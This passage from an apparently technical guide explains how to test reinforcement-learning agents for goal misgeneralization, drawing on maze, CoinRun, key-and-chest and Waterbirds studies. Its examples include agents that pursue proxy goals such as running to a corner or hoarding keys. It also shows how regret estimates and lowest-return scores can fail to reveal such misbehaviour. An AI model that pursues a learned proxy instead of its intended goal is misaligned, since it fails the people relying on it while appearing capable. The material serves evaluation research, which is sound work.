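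Keys and Chests is harder to classify. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, each chest uses up a key, and the episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the keys allow. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The suspected proxy goal is something like "collect keys", but trained mice do open chests, which a mouse that cared only about keys would never do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, but they don't settle on a value, and the best route depends on it.

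The intended goal is no simpler, because a short detour for a second key can be the fastest way to open two chests. With few keys and many chests, both goals favour collecting the keys early and then opening chests, so these levels are approximately non-distinguishing. With many keys and few chests, the proxy goal encourages long detours for keys the mouse will never use. Even then, some layouts don't separate the goals, such as those where all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests and collecting them requires no detour.

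The choice of $C$ matters a good deal here. Suppose a mouse could open the three chests on steps 10, 20 and 30, for a return of about 2.94. If it puts off the last chest until step 70 to gather the remaining keys, it loses only

$$0.999^{29} - 0.999^{69} \approx 0.04.$$

A tester who set $C$ at 0.1 would not count this as a failure. But if the mouse is still looking for keys after step 128, it misses the chest and loses about 0.97. Counting keys and chests, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish these two situations.

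### Adding a second proxy goal

In Waterbirds, a photograph of a gull in a forest belongs to the group "waterbird on land" regardless of what anyone suspects about the classifier. If the tester adds another attribute, such as the time of day, each group splits into smaller ones, but the old boundaries don't change.

Whether a level is distinguishing depends on both the intended goal and the suspected proxy goal. If the intended goal is to reach the cheese, a maze with the cheese on a dish in the middle of the grid is distinguishing when the suspected proxy is the corner, but not when it is the dish. Evaluators therefore have to sort all the levels again whenever they suspect a new proxy goal.

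Suppose a tester suspects both proxies. The maze contains cheese and a dish, and in training both were nearly always in the corner. For simplicity, assume that the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, the dish or the corner, that the mouse can reach each one without crossing another, and that there is no discounting. The three positions can coincide or differ in five ways. For each goal, the table gives the intended return of a mouse that pursues it perfectly.

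| Layout | Seeks cheese | Seeks corner | Seeks dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese on the dish, away from the corner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese in the corner, dish elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dish in the corner, cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three apart | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who considered only the corner as a proxy might move the cheese and the dish together to a new square. The mouse that seeks dishes would then get a perfect score in every variant tested. If the tester moves only the cheese and leaves the dish in the corner, the dish-seeking mouse and the corner-seeking mouse both fail, but the tester can't tell which proxy each one follows because both go to the corner.

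The layout with the cheese, dish and corner all apart distinguishes the three goals, provided the tester records where the mouse ended up. The returns alone can't distinguish a mouse that went to the corner from one that went to the dish, because both score 0. If only returns are available, the tester can combine two other layouts. The corner-seeker fails when the cheese is on the dish and passes when the cheese is in the corner, while the dish-seeker does the reverse.

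The number of layouts grows quickly with the number of goals. With three goals in addition to the cheese, there would be 15 ways for their positions to coincide or differ, and with four there would be 52. A tester needs only one variant in which every candidate goal leads the agent to a different place, if such a variant exists and the agent can handle it.

Two proxies can lead to the same behaviour even in a carefully altered test, as running right and running to the wall did in CoinRun until the wall was made permeable. Langosco and colleagues relate this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In "experimental unidentifiability", two reward functions explain everything an agent has done so far but would call for different behaviour in some other situation, so a new level can tell them apart. In "representational unidentifiability",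 the two functions call for the same behaviour in every situation, for example because one is double the other, so a tester has no reason to look for a level that separates them.

### When the real proxy is missing from the list

In the experiment with the yellow diagonal line, agents usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so they seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze and found that neither colour nor shape quite described the agents' goal.

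A computer image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for bright squares in only the red grid or only the green grid. On a black background, these possibilities call for different choices.

| Choice offered | "Go to the line" | "Go to yellow" | "Go to what is bright in green" | "Go to what is bright in red" |
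|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Line | Gem | Gem | Either |
| Green line or yellow gem | Line | Gem | Either | Gem |
| Red line or green line | Either | Neither | Green line | Red line |

The original test used only the choice in the top row, where "yellow" and "bright in green" both lead to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its training levels. Most agents preferred the gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, though an agent seeking yellow would have no reason to.

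Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, although many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. The colour grid an agent happened to rely on therefore explains much, but not all, of its apparent preference for yellow. They note that one agent seemed to prefer lines, especially green ones.

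One response is to list features instead of goals and test every combination. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this for 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object with a given colour and shape, and in many cases then trained it again on a different object. The test used 24 objects, made from four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never been the goal. Each test maze held two objects, so there were

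$$\binom{24}{2} = \frac{24 \times 23}{2} = 276$$

variants. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes of each and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Testing all 276 pairs takes 27,600 episodes for a single agent. If the objects also came in three sizes, there would be 72 objects and 2,556 pairs, which would take 255,600 episodes. A tester needn't run them all if the agent's preferences are consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the method that ranks chess players, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining quarter, the scores were right 89.73% of the time about which object the agent chose more often. This could save a tester a lot of work in deciding which variants to examine. It is less helpful for finding the worst one, since an error rate of about 10% would mean wrong predictions for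 about 28 of the 276 pairs, and the agent's most surprising choices are likely to be among them.

These results also suggest that it is risky to reuse a list of proxies from one experiment in another. In these mazes, shape guided the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents trained on two objects in turn continued to favour features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. A tester who looked only at the last stage of training would have left those features off the list.

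### How finely to divide the levels

Even with the right proxy, a variant such as "cheese away from the corner" may be too broad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels from one maze, changing only the position of the cheese. They ran each trained policy for 512 steps in every level, then drew a heatmap of the maze in which each square's colour shows the policy's average return when the cheese is there.

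The heatmaps show that the mice's success away from the corner varied by position. The area in which a mouse reliably found the cheese grew as its training included more distinguishing levels, and some policies had blind spots, positions where they failed. A mouse that found the cheese at all but 6 of the 122 positions would score 95% for the whole variant, but its worst score at any single position would be 0.

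Before treating a dark square as a blind spot, a tester has to check that the mouse could have reached the cheese there. The map also covers only one arrangement of walls and one of the eight agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained under each set of conditions, so the blind spots may be elsewhere in another maze or for another agent.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what causes such a pattern. It examines a single agent from the original Procgen experiments, trained in mazes where the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The path to the cheese and the path to the corner usually run together for a while and then separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If they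 never separate, the agent doesn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner.

Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded nearly half because they lacked a decision square or had the cheese in its usual region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The same network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, which suggests that it had learned both goals.

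Its choice was partly predictable. Three measurements of each maze were enough to predict it with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese":

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even between mazes with the same number of steps to walk. The mouse seems to have been drawn to cheese that looked close. A tester could therefore divide "cheese away from the corner" into near and far variants and expect the scores to differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made training levels with a generator that places the cheese within a square region of any chosen size around the corner. A tester could use the same idea to make a series of variants graded by distance.

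Without such a division, a variant's score depends on its mix of near and far mazes. Worst-group accuracy has the same weakness, as the portraits of blond men with glasses showed. Jo and colleagues made a similar change to Waterbirds, so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the ordinary dataset with corrected labels. The drop was much larger in the portraits, where the accuracy of PDE, a method that had done better than Group DRO on the original images, fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

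In a third benchmark, of coloured digits, Jo and colleagues rotated the digits in one group by 90 degrees in the test set. A method called LISA fell from 73.3% to 42.9%. Average accuracy can hide even large changes of this kind. For Group DRO on the portraits, it fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

The finest division isn't always the best, because each new variant needs enough levels and episodes to give a reliable score. Dividing by an irrelevant property, such as wall colour, may also only add noise. Distance from the usual goal is a good property to start with in mazes because there is evidence that it affects the agent's choice.

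### Drawing up the list

The definitions and experiments suggest a way for a tester to proceed.

1. Write down the intended goal, including what it requires in situations that never came up in training, such as whether a red line counts as the target.
2. List whatever went along with the reward in training. Langosco and colleagues found agents following a direction, a location, a visual feature of the goal and a means to the goal, such as keys. They expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that pay off more often.
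3. For each proxy, build levels in which it leads somewhere other than the intended goal. Use a shortest-path calculation to check that the agent can reach both places, that neither blocks the other, and that the rules for ending an episode don't put the intended goal out of reach.
4. Compare the proxies with one another, and add a variant wherever two of them still call for the same behaviour.
5. Divide each variant by any property likely to affect the agent's choice.
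6. Write a simple program that pursues each goal, and run it through the variants to confirm that it succeeds and fails where it should.

The last step also helps when a proxy is hard to express as a reward. It isn't clear what reward function the key-hoarding mouse is following, but it's easy enough to write a program that collects every key before opening the last chest. If that program loses almost no reward in a level, the level is no use for detecting hoarding.

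The most common mistake is probably to change more than the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original colour-and-shape test shrank the picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent saw it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. An agent could therefore have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line, and the original test could not rule this out. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects so that they stayed visible, agents still tended to prefer the gem.

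They also removed dead ends from the maze, since an agent in a narrow passage may have to touch one object to reach the other. Some accidental contact still remained. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% for either object as a complete preference. A tester who expected 100% would have concluded that these agents were undecided.

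A list of variants that works for one agent may also be wrong for another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who chose the variants by studying a few of the other agents would have had little reason to include that pair.

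## Scoring each variant: regret, proxy return and a check of capability

After listing the variants, a tester still has to decide what to measure in each one. Looking for the lowest return tends to pick out levels that no agent could solve, even though it is the obvious counterpart of looking for the lowest accuracy in worst-group testing.

### Why the lowest return misleads

In each of three example mazes, reaching the cheese on step $d$ is worth $0.999^{d-1}$, as before. In the first, the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse goes straight to it. In the second, walls seal off the cheese. In the third, the cheese is 10 steps away, but the mouse runs to the empty corner and stays there.

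| Maze | Best achievable return | The mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese 20 steps away, mouse takes the shortest route | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Walls seal off the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese 10 steps away, mouse ignores it | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |

The second and third mazes tie for the lowest return, although the mouse did nothing wrong in the second. Regret, the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets, picks out the third maze alone. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and an intended goal $R$, it is

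$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In a large test, the lowest return is almost certain to be useless. A batch of 256 mazes with randomly placed cheese would contain about 18 unsolvable ones, so the lowest return would be 0 for both a perfect mouse and one that never moves.

Averaging the returns within each variant doesn't solve the problem. The cheese is unreachable in about 18% of the mazes that have it in the corner, compared with 7% of the others. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in every solvable corner maze but misses it in a tenth of the solvable mazes that have it elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, its average return is 0.82 with the cheese in the corner and 0.84 with the cheese elsewhere. The corner variant therefore has the worse return, even though the mouse made no mistakes there. Its average regret is 0 in the corner variant and 0.09 in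 the other, so regret correctly identifies the other variant as the worse one.

The same flaw affects training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can have the highest possible worst-case return and still pursue a proxy goal. If even one maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so all policies tie for best, including one that always runs to the corner.

Removing the unsolvable mazes only partly helps. Suppose the shortest route to the cheese in the hardest remaining maze takes 60 steps. No policy can earn more than $0.999^{59} \approx 0.943$ there, so a policy is optimal by this standard if it takes that route and earns at least 0.943 in every other maze. In a maze with the cheese 20 steps away, a mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on step 36 earns 0.966, so the objective does not penalize the detour.

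Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They changed three training methods that select levels with high estimated regret to select levels with low return instead. The methods soon filled their stores of levels with mazes in which the mouse earned nothing. Mice trained this way did badly even in mazes like those in ordinary training, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. This is a more basic failure than the one in the proof, since these mice never became skilled enough to pursue any goal well.

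### Finding the best achievable return

To calculate regret, a tester needs the best achievable return in each level, which a tester can't learn by running the agent. In small environments, a program can compute it exactly. For the cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the number of steps $d$ in the shortest route. The best return is then $\gamma^{d-1}$, or 0 if there is no route. The program must also account for the rules that end an episode. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, it treats the dish as a wall unless the cheese is on it.

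Keys and Chests takes more work because the order of collection matters. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the mouse can open three chests. A plan consists of three keys in some order, three chests in some order, and one of five ways to interleave them so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The number of plans is

$$(10 \times 9 \times 8) \times (3 \times 2 \times 1) \times 5 = 21{,}600.$$

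The program adds up the walking distances for each plan to find the steps $s_1, s_2, s_3$ on which the mouse would open the chests. The plan's return is $\gamma^{s_1-1} + \gamma^{s_2-1} + \gamma^{s_3-1}$, and the highest of the 21,600 returns is the best achievable one. The mouse might walk over another key or chest on its way, but this can only raise its return, and another plan in the list already covers the resulting order. The approach doesn't scale well, since with four chests instead of three there would be about 1.7 million plans.

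Regret also depends on how much reward is available. In a level with three chests, a mouse that earns 2.00 out of a possible 2.94 has a regret of 0.94 and misses about a third of the reward. In a maze with one piece of cheese, a mouse that earns 0.10 on average out of a possible 0.99 has a regret of 0.89 and misses nine tenths. Testers should rank levels by regret if they care about the total reward missed. To measure how completely the agent fails, they can divide regret by the best achievable return, leaving out unsolvable levels, where that return is 0.

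When the maximum return in a level can't be computed exactly, a common substitute is the highest return observed there. Apart from lucky runs in levels that involve chance, this can't exceed the true maximum, so it tends to underestimate regret. The error is worst when the only runs come from the agent under test. In the third maze, a mouse that always ignores the cheese has never scored above 0, so its estimated regret is $0 - 0 = 0$, the same as in an unsolvable maze.

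Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the effects of this bias in Keys and Chests. When they used the estimate to select training levels, their more flexible selection method did worse than ordinary training on random levels. The same method did well when they used exact best returns instead. They attribute the difference to how rarely a mouse does well by chance in levels with few chests.

A tester can avoid the worst of this problem by taking runs from other sources, such as a person, a scripted program or another agent. Human scores served this purpose in the simplified Atari games. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method that trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first agent's. If the antagonist reaches the cheese in the third maze on step 30, the estimate is 0.971,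 close to the true 0.991, but the estimate is 0 if the antagonist has also learned to run to the corner.

Two agents trained on the same levels may well share a habit like this, so the reference agent should be one trained on levels where the goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such agents to indicate the highest return to expect in their test mazes.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different problem. The antagonist may get no useful learning signal and so give a poor estimate. The paper also discusses FARR, which trains a new policy for every level it evaluates. This is more direct, but it takes so much training that, with a fixed amount available, better estimates mean evaluating fewer levels. The paper's own method learns a classifier that predicts which environment settings are feasible, which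 may be enough for a test where the agent either succeeds or fails.

### Estimates that follow success instead of regret

Methods that select training levels by regret have to score thousands of levels quickly, so they usually rely on the agent's own predictions. Many agents learn a value function $V$, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. One popular estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, compares these predictions with the highest return so far in the level, $R_{\max}$, and averages the difference over the $T$ steps of an episode:

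$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

Another, positive value loss or PVL, measures how much better the episode went than the agent predicted:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\Bigr), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the error in the agent's prediction at step $k$, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later errors. A step contributes zero if things went worse than predicted from that step on.

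In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that drives to a goal using a laser rangefinder. They took an agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. In solvable levels, regret is high where success is low, so MaxMC tended to be higher where regret was lower. PVL was very noisy and gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions are poor because it sees so little of the map at once. They conclude that the usual estimates track success rate instead of regret. But the correlation for MaxMC was only slight, so for JaxNav it may be safer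 to conclude that the estimates contain little information about regret.

The problem seems to be the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents on levels with a high failure rate, $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. When they used only solvable levels, the failure rate was close to true regret and the agents did very well. The same score worked badly once they also allowed unsolvable levels, because it favoured those levels, just as the lowest return does.

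Their main proposal is to train on levels with high "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and training on it produced more robust agents than the usual estimates did in several environments. However, it is a poor way to score a test. In the third maze, a mouse that ignores the cheese every time has a success rate of 0, so learnability is 0 even though regret is 0.991.

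Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why both older estimates miss hard levels. An agent usually does worse than it predicted in a hard level, and PVL counts that as zero. MaxMC needs at least one successful run, which may never happen. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for the most promising point the agent passed through. If the predictions are accurate and nothing in the level depends on chance, then

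$$\text{best return} \;\geq\; \max_{n}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k} r_k + \gamma^{n} V(s_n)\Bigr),$$

because another policy could copy the agent's actions up to step $n$ and then continue as the agent normally does. Subtracting $V(s_0)$, the agent's expected return from the start, gives a lower bound on regret. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.4 at the start and 0.9 ten steps later, then wanders off without having earned anything. Its regret is at least $0.999^{10} \times 0.9 - 0.4 \approx 0.49$. The full method averages a version of this calculation over the whole episode.

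Mead and colleagues tested the new estimate in mazes where a locked door may block the route and the agent must first fetch a key. They trained agents with prioritized level replay, using each estimate to rank the levels, and tested them on hand-designed mazes. Agents trained with PVL or MaxMC did extremely poorly. Those trained with the new estimate outperformed agents from every existing method in the comparison, including training on learnable levels.

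Even so, the new estimate could miss the mouse that always runs to the corner. Mead and colleagues score any level the agent has never solved as zero, to avoid rewarding unsolvable levels, and that would include every maze where the mouse always ignores the cheese. The estimate also depends on the agent's predictions of reward, which can follow a proxy too. In CoinRun, those predictions barely responded to the coin, so they would not have shown that the agent had passed up a chance to collect it.

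*TRACED* (2025) proposes an approximation of regret that takes the environment's transitions into account, while *PACE* (2026) argues that errors in the value function distort the existing scores and replaces those scores with a measure of the agent's learning progress. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that a bad estimate can favour levels where the agent fails through randomness and overlook more informative ones. Researchers developed these estimates to choose training levels with little compute. A tester with a few hundred fixed levels often has enough compute for an exact solution or a strong reference agent, and should use one where possible.

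### Levels the agent cannot tell apart

Regret compares an agent with the best policy for each level, and that policy may rely on information the agent doesn't have. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing.

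If the agent turns left with probability $q$, its regret is $2(1-q)$ when the goal is on the left and $2q$ when the goal is on the right. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by turning left or right with equal probability, which gives a regret of 1 in both mazes. This is irreducible regret, which no policy that sees only what the agent sees can avoid.

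Scoring an agent only by its highest regret can hide real failures. Beukman and colleagues add ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there, less than its regret of 1 in the T-shaped mazes. The highest regret in the whole test would therefore be 1 both for the best possible agent and for one that chooses at random in the T-shaped mazes and never solves an ordinary one.

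The solution is to compare the agent with policies that have the same information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how to separate the two parts of regret. Let $\Phi$ be the set of policies available to an agent with a limited view, and let $\Lambda$ be a mix of levels. If $G_{\Phi}$ is regret relative to the best policy in $\Phi$ for each level, then

$$G_{\Phi}(\pi;\Lambda) = \Bigl[\max_{\pi'\in\Phi} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda)\Bigr] + \min_{\pi'\in\Phi} G_{\Phi}(\pi';\Lambda).$$

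The part in square brackets is avoidable because it is the agent's shortfall from the best single policy for the whole mix. The last term is the irreducible regret. Suppose the goal is on the left in 90% of the T-shaped mazes. Always turning left gives an average return of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An agent that could see the goal would get 1, so the irreducible regret is 0.2. An agent that chooses at random has an average return of 0 and a total regret of 1, of which 0.8 is avoidable.

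A tester can group levels that look alike to the agent into one variant and report only the regret the agent could have avoided. This isn't necessary in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the mouse sees the whole grid. In JaxNav, the robot's laser has a range of 6 metres on a map 11 metres across, so comparing the robot with the shortest route would penalize it for entering dead ends it couldn't see. The best policy for such a limited view is usually hard to find, so a strong reference agent with the same sensors is a more practical standard.

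### Separating a wrong goal from a missing skill

High regret shows that an agent could have done better, but a wrong goal and a missing skill can both produce it. To tell them apart, a tester can record three things for each variant:

- regret on the intended goal
- return on the proxy goal in the same levels
- regret in matched levels, where the two goals agree

Measuring proxy return takes no extra runs, because the tester can apply the proxy reward function to the episodes already recorded.

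Matched levels should resemble the originals in everything except whether the goals agree. This is easy with the dish, since the tester can leave the cheese where it is and move the dish underneath it. If the mouse reaches that square only when the dish is there, it has the skill to make the journey. A corner can't move, so the tester has to move the cheese there instead, preferably in mazes where the corner is about as far from the start as the cheese was.

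The table shows how to interpret some common patterns. The numbers are invented, with a best achievable return of 1 for either goal and no discounting.

| Regret on the intended goal | Return on the proxy goal | Regret in matched levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | The agent pursues the proxy goal, a case of goal misgeneralization |
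| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.90 | The agent lacks the skill for this kind of level |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | The agent follows some other proxy, or lacks a skill that only these levels demand |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | The agent pursues each goal part of the time |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | The agent achieves both goals, so the levels don't force a choice |

If an agent pursues each goal part of the time, the tester should look at the scores for individual levels, because splitting the variant into smaller groups, for example by distance, may reveal a group with a much worse score. If the agent achieves both goals in the same episode, the tester could force it to choose by ending the episode when it reaches the corner, just as reaching the dish ends the episode in the dish mazes.

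Proxy return needs a baseline and a ceiling, just as the number of coins collected in CoinRun did. A mouse on its way to the cheese may pass through the corner by accident. A mouse that wants only the corner may also be unable to get there. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate with the cheese placed at random, the corner square is itself a wall 25% of the time. If the corner is open, other walls probably cut it off about 18% of the time, as they do when the cheese is there. Even a perfect corner-seeker would therefore reach the corner in only about

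$$0.75 \times 0.82 \approx 0.62$$

of these mazes. A proxy return of 0.6 would look like a divided goal when in fact it is close to the maximum. Calculating regret on the proxy goal as well, with the same shortest-path program, avoids this mistake.

The reward function for the main score also needs care, because designers often add small rewards to help an agent learn. JaxNav, for example, rewards the robot for getting closer to its goal and penalizes it for passing too near an obstacle. If those terms aren't part of the intended goal, the regret calculation should leave them out. Rutherford and colleagues mostly report how often the robot reaches its goal.

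### How researchers have made the check

Langosco and colleagues used a simple version of this scoring in CoinRun. In levels like those in training, where the coin is usually at the right end, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and treated this as a failure of capability. In levels with the coin in a random place, they counted how often the agent missed it and reached the end anyway. The second count combines regret and proxy return in a single event, since the agent has to fail at the intended goal while achieving the proxy.

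Abdel Sadek and colleagues did a fuller check in all three of their environments, running each trained mouse in 256 levels where the goals agree and 256 where they mostly diverge. In the second set, they recorded both the intended return and a proxy score. When the proxy goal was the corner, the mouse scored 1 the first time it got there. When it was the dish, the mouse scored 1 for collecting it.

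Keys and Chests has no clear proxy reward, so the average number of keys the mouse carried was measured instead. With only three chests, a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably collected too many. This is a useful substitute, but it has no natural maximum to compare with, and it doesn't show how much reward the mouse lost by collecting extra keys.

When the goals agreed, the mice did well in the two cheese environments, whatever mix of levels they had trained on. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except for mice trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which were unfamiliar with levels that had few keys. When the goals diverged, training conditions that produced low intended returns tended to produce high proxy scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the mice were still capable enough to pursue the proxy goal, which makes the failures cases of goal misgeneralization.

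This is good evidence, especially for the dish, because a mouse can reach only one of the two separated objects before the episode ends. The evidence is weaker for the corner, because a mouse can visit it on its way to the cheese. The two batches also contain different mazes, so they don't show that a mouse could have reached the cheese in a particular maze where it failed.

### What the check cannot settle

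Matched levels test the skills an agent needs when the goals agree, but pursuing the intended goal may require other skills when they diverge. For example, an agent that has always found the coin at the right end of the level has had little reason to learn to turn back for one it has passed, and levels with the coin at the right end would not expose this gap. A high proxy return would still show that the agent behaves as if its goal were to go right, but not whether it could collect the coin if it tried.

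*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing goals separately from skills. It studies programs that watch an expert and infer its reward function. In each new environment, the researchers compute a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward, then measure how far its return under the true reward falls short of the expert's optimum. The environments are small enough to solve exactly, so any shortfall comes from an error in the inferred goal.

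They report the largest shortfall over 1,000 environments whose dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state) are new to the program. When the 10 training environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the worst-case shortfall was 0.126 for their best method, 0.196 for a method that used each training environment in turn, and 0.244 for one that learned from a single environment. These figures aren't directly comparable with regret in the mouse mazes, because the returns include a bonus for acting unpredictably. The approach also requires an explicit reward function to plan with. An ordinary trained agent has only its policy, so its goals and skills are much harder to test separately.

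The three scores can also suggest the wrong proxy. If the dish is in the corner, for example, a mouse that seeks the dish looks like one that seeks the corner. Scoring the same episodes against every suspected proxy takes almost no extra work and shows where two of them still predict the same behaviour, but it doesn't help with a proxy that nobody has thought of. An agent pursuing an unknown proxy may do well in the matched levels and then show high regret and low proxy return in the new ones, but an agent that lacks a skill needed in the new levels produces the same pattern. If the unknown proxy calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in every variant on the list, the agent will get a perfect score.

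## Searching for bad variants that nobody listed

A tester can look for a proxy that nobody listed by finding levels where the agent does badly and checking what they have in common. Researchers have tried this on classifiers, because labelling the misleading attribute in every training image is expensive and requires someone to notice the attribute first.

### Inferring groups from a classifier's mistakes

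A network that trains only briefly tends to learn the easy cue, so its mistakes should include many of the images in which the cue is misleading. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use this to find neglected groups without group labels. They train a network for a limited number of passes through the data and collect the training images it gets wrong, which they call the error set. They then train a second network on data in which those images are repeated many times. Training of the first network has to stop early because a network that fits the training set perfectly makes no mistakes on it.

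Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each Waterbirds group is in the error set. Multiplying each group's figure by its share of the training set gives its share of the error set.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1% |

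The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But more than half of the set is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds in general are fairly rare in the training set. Someone looking through these errors would probably notice the surplus of waterbirds before any pattern in the backgrounds.

The second network reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image. However, Liu and colleagues chose the training settings using a separate set of images with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. As few as 119 labelled images were enough to choose the settings well, but somebody still has to know that the background is the attribute to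 label.

Mistakes can also have causes unrelated to a misleading cue. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that the first network may overfit, which leaves the second with little to learn from. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes how even a good model will disagree with incorrect labels, so wrongly labelled images from the large groups can outnumber images from the small group. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 240 images would be mislabelled, compared with only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

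Test sets built from a model's failures have the same weakness. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images that the study's checks flagged as mislabelled. A low score on a mislabelled photograph, like a low score on a maze with no route to the cheese, reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

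### How a search over levels works

A tester could do the same with an agent by running it on thousands of generated levels and studying the ones it fails. That wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the generator never puts the coin anywhere but the right end. A search over environments can go further, because an optimizer changes the levels themselves:

1. Describe each level by a set of numbers, such as the coordinates of the cheese and whether each square is a wall.
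2. Rule out levels that break the game's rules or that no policy could solve, using a shortest-path program or a strong reference agent.
3. Choose an objective, a number that is high when the level is of interest. The simplest choice is the agent's failure rate.
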